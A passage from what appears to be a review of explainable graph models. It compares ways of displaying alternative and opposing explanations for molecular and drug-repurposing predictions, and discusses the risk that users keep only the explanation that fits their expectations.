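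The number of possible answers may help explain why the results differ. With two answers, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so two separate lists contain no more information than a single explanation with signs. With three possible prices, people could compare evidence that they would not otherwise have seen. MEGAN's positive and negative channels for regression are closer to the two-answer case.

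### Choosing a display

Alternative explanations and opposing evidence need different displays. The table compares four options.

| Display | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate panels | Alternatives with little in common | Repeats any shared parts |
| Signed colours | Evidence for and against | Does not distinguish "either" from "both" |
| Shared core plus differences | Alternatives that overlap | No use if they have no common part |
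| One explanation, others on request | Quick decisions | Some readers never see the others |

Separate panels make it clear that each explanation is sufficient on its own, but the reader has to compare them. In the earlier example of a carbon ring with both an NH₂ and an NO₂ group, both panels would show the ring. A single panel can show the ring once and label the two groups as alternatives. The labels are essential because highlighting everything in one colour would suggest that the prediction requires both groups.

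Merging explanations can cause the same confusion. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) groups paths by the types of nodes and links they contain, takes the highest-scoring path from each group, and merges them into one graph. This removes repetition but does not show whether each path is enough on its own. In Chen and colleagues' tests of GraphExp, the merged explanations reproduced the original predictions best, but they were also the largest.

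Signed colours are compact, but two panels are better if the same atom raises the prediction through one channel and lowers it through another. Colours also cannot show whether two positive motifs are alternatives or both necessary. A short label would show this by giving the outputs for each motif alone and for the molecule with that motif removed.

Showing the other explanations only on request saves space, but readers may not open them. In Kornowicz's study, only 57 of the 91 people who had to click to see the evidence (63 percent) opened it in all four rounds. An interface should at least show how many other explanations there are and whether they give different reasons, so that the reader knows what the first one leaves out.

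DrugExplorer combines several of these ideas. It groups paths of the same type into a single row and shows the number of paths in each group. Users can expand a row to see the individual paths, or hide it. This suits a prediction with dozens of similar paths, although Wang and colleagues did not test the grouping in their comparison of displays. In interviews, participants said it was easy to understand, but five wanted more biological detail about the nodes and links.

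### Choosing the explanation one likes

Given several explanations, people may accept the one that fits their expectations and ignore the rest. Chen and colleagues present this choice as an advantage of GraphExp, because a user can look through the alternatives and find the one that "best fits her mental model". But an explanation that makes sense to the user may not be the one that matters most for judging the model.

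Suppose a model calls a molecule toxic if it contains either a nitro group or a harmless group that happened to be common among the toxic molecules in the training data. For a molecule with both groups, a chemist might accept the nitro group as the explanation and dismiss the harmless group as noise. The chemist would then trust a model that also calls harmless molecules toxic.

The interviews about DrugExplorer show how this could happen. Participants judged explanations largely by their medical knowledge, and they hid types of path that made no biological sense to them. Wang and colleagues suggest using these choices as feedback to improve the model, which could be valuable, but hiding a path does not stop the model from using it. When an explanation did not match their usual reasoning, participants tended to add their own information until it did, though they were less confident in the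 result.

One reply is that a single explanation also involves selection, because the explainer has already chosen which one to return. It may have returned the smallest explanation, or the one its random starting values led to. In the toxicity example, a single highlight might show only the nitro group, and the chemist would not see the other. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) similarly argues that several explanations are more likely to meet users' unstated needs.

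The reply is a good reason not to hide the alternatives, but it does not show that readers will use them well. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured how often people dismiss an explanation that the model uses. A fixed order and a visible count of hidden explanations would make selective reading easier to notice. Asking people to predict the model's output, as Shitole and colleagues did, would test for selective reading directly. In the example, a chemist who had dismissed the harmless group would expect the output to fall without the nitro group, and would see that it did not.
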